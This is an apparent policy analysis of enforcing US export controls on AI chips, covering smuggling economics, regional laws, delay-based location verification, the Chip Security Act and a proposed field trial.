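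Inspecting a data centre reveals little about who is renting its chips, because the racks look the same whoever logs in. To enforce the 12-million limit, BIS needs contracts, payment records and usage logs. An accountant in Washington may be more useful for this than another officer in Singapore, provided that hosts hand over accurate records.

Fines alone are unlikely to deter smugglers. The Export Control Reform Act allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. A smuggler who buys servers for $1 million and sells them at Epoch AI's estimated markup, for $1.5 million to $2 million, makes a profit of $500,000 to $1 million. With a $2 million fine imposed after the sale, smuggling remains profitable on average unless the authorities collect the full fine on at least a quarter to a half of all shipments. Epoch AI's central guess is that only about a quarter of smuggling has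 come to light. The calculation leaves out transport costs and payments to middlemen, which lower the profit, and any money or goods the courts confiscate in addition to the fine.

The threat of prison deters people the United States can arrest more than it deters brokers who stay in Hong Kong or Shenzhen. The maximum sentence is 20 years, and several defendants lived in California, Texas or New York.

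Prosecutions also come too late to stop the chips. Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants about ten months after the busiest alleged shipments, and arrests in March 2026 concerned an order placed in October 2023. Listing a company is simpler than prosecuting it, but BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List only about two years after opening an investigation and 17 months after Nvidia had put it on its own "no sell" list. BIS could have stopped far more chips by delaying shipments while it asked questions, and the new licence requirement allows it to do this by default.

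### The law in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

American officials depend on governments that have their own reasons to host data centres. Malaysia made the clearest legal change in July 2025, when it introduced export permits that give customs officers grounds to stop a shipment to China. The permits do not limit who may use a chip inside Malaysia.

A Malaysian host can comply with local law and still violate US controls on AI chips. A Malaysian court would have no obvious reason to help enforce those controls, so the US government's main tool is its power to limit the supply of chips.

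Singapore has relied on its existing law, charging people with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers. EconoTimes quotes two ministries as saying they were "studying the details" of the November rule, and reports that they were looking for ways to give Singaporean businesses trusted access to the technology. They were consulting companies and US authorities, but did not announce a matching law.

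Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so exporters need a permit before sending them strategic technology. The list does little to stop purchases through front companies that are not on it, but the Keelung indictments of August 2026 suggest that Taiwanese prosecutors are willing to pursue unlisted intermediaries.

BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status under US export rules. The threat could persuade a government to investigate companies it would otherwise leave alone. But carrying it out could also punish a whole country for smugglers its officials had failed to find, and BIS does not say how it would distinguish such a failure from tolerance.

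### What stricter enforcement costs

In the first estimate of lost business, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Tencent's contract in Japan cost about $80,000 a chip for three years. At that price, $12.58 billion would rent about 157,000 B200s for three years. That is equivalent to about 390,000 H100s, more than a third of all the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rented.

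This comparison assumes that all the lost business came from similar Chinese contracts, which is unlikely. Some of it may involve other customers in the five countries who are waiting for licences. Where the contracts were Chinese, BIS intended the cancellations, so the same dollars count as both a cost to the hosts and a success for the policy. The hosts will lose less if they find other customers, as some were trying to do in November.

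These measures will also burden customers with no connection to China. Hosts have to investigate who owns each large customer, and a university in Bangkok may wait for a licence to buy servers that a university in Madrid can buy without one. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS did not publish country-by-country evidence of diversion. Public records readily support including Malaysia, but Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain because none of the main American prosecutions involves a route through it.

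Tan expected Southeast Asian governments to object to losing revenue and to American control over infrastructure on their own soil. They could lose future business as well as revenue from their present data centres. Tan cites a forecast that the region's market for renting data-centre space to companies for their servers will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. If these countries choose Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, they might also adopt Chinese technical standards.

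Foreign buyers are unlikely to switch to Chinese chips soon, because China has too few to export. The risk will grow if Huawei expands production, and it will depend partly on how quickly BIS handles ordinary licence applications. A Malaysian company that would put up with a three-week wait could have good reason to try another supplier if the wait were nine months.

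## Checking where a chip is: location verification

Between inspections, BIS has to rely on what owners say about their chips. Location verification, any technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, could give the agency firmer evidence. The leading proposal is to time a chip's reply to a signal sent over the internet. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a bill that would accept this method, along with several less technical ones, as a safeguard for exported chips. The physics is sound, but little published evidence shows how often the method would go wrong in practice. The method also doesn't identify who is using a chip, so it could reduce smuggling but not offshore rental.

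### How the timing works

Brass and Aarne proposed the method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Modern AI chips contain a secret key, a long number unique to each chip, which they use to prove their identity. The manufacturer holds a matching public key that can confirm the chip's digital signature but cannot produce one. A check has four steps:

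1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm which chip signed.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an old answer and play it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

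greatest distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2.

Suppose a company says its chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip 5 milliseconds after contacting it. The chip must be within 500 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, and one from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20.

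The response time gives only the chip's maximum distance from the server. A chip that responds in 5 milliseconds could be in Singapore, southern Malaysia or part of Sumatra, and this server's measurement cannot distinguish between them. That is precise enough for a rule meant to keep chips out of China.

Delaying a chip's answer makes the chip look further away than it is. For a chip in Malaysia, this would only make the owner look suspicious. The owner of a chip in Shenzhen needs it to look closer than it is, and changing the software cannot do that because it cannot shorten the time the signal needs to travel.

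Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that fast private connections could make a chip seem closer than it is. This could defeat a check that compares response times with ordinary internet delays, but it is much less of a threat to a check based on the physical limit on signal speed. Even a radio signal, which travels at about 300 kilometres a millisecond, would need more than 17 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Hong Kong and back. To allow for such connections, regulators would only have to set the cut-off some way below the limit for fibre.

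### What the accuracy depends on

Signals rarely take the shortest path, because cables bend around coasts and internet companies may send traffic through a distant city. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a paper on locating web servers, cites research that found an extra delay of about 5 milliseconds at the edge of the network. That delay alone could make a chip in the next building appear to be up to 500 kilometres away.

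Delays from detours and processing hardly matter for confirming that a chip is in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal between them needs at least 3 milliseconds for the round trip. The reply could be delayed by another 16 milliseconds and still reach Singapore before any reply from Hainan could. Confirming that a chip is in Hanoi is much harder, because the city is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China, and the usual delay at the network's edge is longer than that.

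Using more servers narrows down the chip's location and makes it more likely that at least one has a direct connection to the chip. The 2016 paper uses three servers that surround the claimed location. Each server's timing limits the target to a circle on the map, and the target must be where the circles overlap. Each server can also repeat the test and keep its fastest result, since congestion can only lengthen the journey.

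Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that the network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, would add less than $1 million. Even $12.5 million is no more than Megaspeed apparently paid for about 280 GB300 chips. The server and firmware estimates all come from IAPS, which proposed the method. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

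Every millisecond a chip spends processing its answer also adds 100 kilometres to the calculated distance. Engineers can subtract the minimum processing time if they know it, but an owner who found a way to answer faster could then make the chip appear closer than it is.

The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. The timing shows only that the holder of the key is nearby, so if someone extracted the key, a decoy could answer from Malaysia while the chip ran in China. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the relevant security features to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Smugglers have that access. It is unclear how much such an attack would cost per chip, and an attack that worked only in a specialist laboratory would not help smugglers move thousands of servers.

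Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by tiny differences left by the manufacturing process. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time when they used the better match from two runs.

The test was small, and it did not establish whether the fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages or changes temperature. Each run also took about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the uncertainty in distance would be 2,900 kilometres, which is more than the distance between Singapore and Hong Kong. Tee and Happel recognise that irregular running times could hide the fact that a chip has moved. For now, their technique is better at identifying a chip than at locating it.

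### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Developers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary" and give no error figures for it. According to Transformer, the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a regulator could rent much of the network instead of building it.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Avellar and Grunewald say the location feature measures delays to servers run by Nvidia and would reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia confirmed the capability to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite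 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

The tool is optional, so smugglers will leave it off, though honest companies may want it for managing their equipment. To enforce export controls, a government would have to make responses to location checks mandatory and decide what happens when a chip doesn't respond. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia would have an obvious conflict if its own servers showed that a large customer's chips were missing.

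A full system could take as little as six months, according to an IAPS estimate cited by Transformer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the method as highly feasible, but allows two to four years. The estimates may differ partly because a treaty between rival governments needs stronger protection against tampering than an export rule does.

### Other ways of locating a chip

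Satellite positioning is more precise than timing, but its signals are too weak to pass through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that newer services, such as the authenticated signal from Europe's Galileo satellites, may be harder to fake. The receiver would still need an antenna with a view of the sky, and investigators would have to know that the antenna and the chip were in the same place.

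A tracker packed with a server can show where the shipment is in transit, when the chip is switched off and cannot respond to a location check. But it only tracks the box, and in several of the alleged smuggling schemes somebody repacked the goods.

Avellar and Grunewald rate six methods that regulators could introduce within about a year:

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
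| Timed signals | High | No information until someone installs the chip |
| On-site inspections | High | Expensive, and inspectors need access |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Need a chip registry and trained staff abroad |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Staged or AI-generated pictures |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Staged or AI-generated pictures |
| Export documents | Low | Forged papers and hidden owners |

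With return requests, the least familiar method, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate by an established courier. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would be hard to get to Kuala Lumpur in time. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the disruption would be small because data centres already swap out faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. The rate may differ for Blackwell chips, which Nvidia sells in large racks. CSET considers timed signals more robust than return requests or video.

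Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which neighbouring systems regularly check that they are still together. These checks would detect if a thief took one server, but not if somebody moved the entire cluster. The systems would not need contact with the outside world.

All of these checks require a list of the chips that should be there. Avellar and Grunewald draw a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because its early inspections relied heavily on checking individual facilities. A chip inspector who visits only the data centres on an exporter's list could make the same mistake. The best combination is probably the one CSET recommends, with timed signals for routine checks and physical inspections to follow up suspicious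 results.

### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, among the cosponsors. Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips have "location verification" before export. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring such features.

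The bill has since become slower and more flexible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Huizenga then offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. Its "chip security mechanisms" include:

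- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American-headquartered company or its subsidiary, or from another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed signals to a trusted landmark server
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

An exporter might therefore satisfy the Act without any technical location check if Commerce accepts audits or statements instead. American companies that make such statements must certify that they keep continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. A statement like this would suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Johor, but it would be much less reassuring from a company like Megaspeed, which Nvidia had certified as a cloud partner.

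| Provision | May 2025 bill | 2026 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Reports of possible diversion | Mandatory, within 180 days | Within one year; mandatory in March, optional in June |
| Study of stronger safeguards | Within one year | Within two years |
| Adopting the stronger safeguards | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |

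The June text adds two earlier steps, a report to Congress after 210 days and proposed regulations after 270. If the president signs the Act at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to impose the basic requirement. Stronger safeguards could take until the end of 2030.

In the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises these deadlines and the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The wording does not prevent Commerce from requiring surprise visits, but it does not oblige it to.

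The June amendment also lets Commerce waive the requirements if it finds, among other things, that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and that foreign chips outside the rules are available in sufficient volume. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Huawei's small output would make sufficient volume hard to show today, though perhaps not in 2030.

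By October 2026 the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the final package. His approval was the last one needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026). In November MIT Technology Review had named the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills under consideration, so it is presumably in the package with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts. Bloomberg expected the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the negotiators can still change the details.

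BIS could act without the new law. Grunewald and Fist proposed in 2025 that BIS require foreign owners, as a condition of their export licences, to prove periodically that their chips are outside China. The November 2026 rule created many more licences to which BIS could attach this condition.

### Whether the industry can build it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a July 2025 letter, the association and other industry groups had complained about "burdensome" requirements and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated.

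Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia had been more positive in private. He said the company's representatives reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral source, but the H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence make his account believable.

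The association is right that the method is largely untested, since a company may be able to write the software without knowing how it will perform across a million chips in hundreds of data centres. The word "infeasible" is harder to defend, because the June amendment does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes, and it accepts audits, which companies already know how to do. The amendment also adopts part of the industry's request by making Commerce consult companies and report on feasibility first.

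The Tech Policy Press article *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking does not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. Owners do sell servers, return them for repair and move them between sites, which would cause false alarms if each country or company kept its own records. To avoid this, CSET proposes making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner.

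### The argument over backdoors

Transformer reports that the bill appears to have fuelled Chinese suspicion that American chips contain backdoors, which give outsiders hidden access to a system, or kill switches, which let someone disable it remotely. In 2025 the Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that both were a bad idea.

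Timed signals reveal that a particular chip is switched on and roughly how far from the server it might be, but they don't give the server access to the chip's data or any control over it. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page in favour of the bill, says the bill's text "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

This overstates what the June amendment does. It says that the section does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area, but it does not ban them. The May 2025 bill gave critics better grounds for concern, because it directed Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, verified before the chip could connect. A foreign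 buyer could reasonably worry that a location check is the first step towards remote control.

The check also adds software that accepts outside messages, which can always have flaws. Independent experts could inspect the code, and a data centre could route the signals through a restricted connection. These precautions would do more to address technical objections than to reassure governments that distrust the United States.

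John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, told Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI. Buyers might turn to Huawei, though it has few chips to sell them for now. Buyers that already accept American licences and audits may not mind an extra location signal, but those in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that fear losing access in a future dispute may object more.

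### Old chips and silent chips

Location verification would do little about the smuggled chips already in China. Many of them have the necessary keys, but their owners have no reason to install software that reports the chips' location. The June amendment applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it mostly wouldn't cover chips that stay with their current owners, though BIS could require owners to update these chips before buying more.

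Chips can also disappear before their first location check. In the Houston and Super Micro cases, the servers allegedly left for China without entering service at the data centres named in the paperwork, so a system that locates chips by timing their responses would have had nothing to measure. To flag such cases, the system would need a record of each chip at export and a deadline for its first response. The deadline would have to allow for honest buyers, who sometimes wait months for space and power.

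Once a smuggled chip stops answering location checks, it looks much like one that has broken, gone into storage or lost its connection. Some secure data centres deliberately have no internet connection and would need audits instead. Suppose 1 million chips abroad had to answer every month and 1% failed to do so for innocent reasons. BIS would have 10,000 unresponsive chips to explain, in addition to any that had been smuggled.

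Faulty chips tend to be scattered, while chips in a diverted shipment would all stop responding at once, so investigators could start with the hosts that had lost hundreds of chips together. In the Megaspeed case, they would have had a list of the missing chips' serial numbers instead of a 50,000-chip discrepancy between two sets of records. Non-working replicas like those allegedly shown to Super Micro's auditors would also fail the check, since they could not sign a response.

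The March version of the Act required a report to BIS whenever a safeguard failed to confirm that a chip was still outside the forbidden countries, including when the chip did not respond. The June version only permits Commerce to require such reports. The change could determine whether the system is useful, because smugglers have little reason to let a chip in China respond to a location check.

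Location verification can deter smugglers even if it doesn't catch them all. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, told Marketplace that it may make them less likely to try. Verification would also show which exporter sold the missing chips. CSET concludes that the method would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that its "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention.

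Location verification doesn't restrict rental. A chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia passes every location check because it is where its owner says it is. BIS needs other evidence to enforce the November 2026 rule on rental. Avellar and Grunewald propose a separate audit of how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to their customers.

### A trial that would test it

CSET suggests that BIS first let companies try different methods and then require the ones that work. The trial would be most informative if the people running the servers did not know where all the chips were. An independent team could install several thousand chips across Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam and Japan, then secretly move some to places as far from the servers as southern China is. A second team, with physical access to the chips and expert knowledge of their security, would try to make the moved chips appear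 to be in their original locations.

The trial should report how often the system misses a moved chip and how often it raises a false alarm. If the team moved 300 chips and the system detected every move, BIS could be about 95% confident that the system would miss fewer than 1% of similar moves. Measuring false alarms takes a larger test because so many chips are where they should be. With no false alarms among 10,000 chips, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 alarms for every million chips checked. The chips would have to be spread over many sites, since those in one building share a network and would tend to fail the check together.

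Some of the servers should stay in their boxes, and others should go missing on the way. This would test whether BIS could tell a delayed installation from a diversion, and how many days and inspectors it needed. Results for Hanoi and Singapore should be separate, because a method could fail near the border and still have a good average.

Once the system was in use, investigators could test it further by checking the serial number of every smuggled chip they recovered in China to see whether BIS had flagged it beforehand. If BIS had flagged 80 out of 100, the system would probably be detecting most smuggled chips, provided that the recovered ones were typical. If BIS had flagged only ten, smugglers would have found a way around the system.
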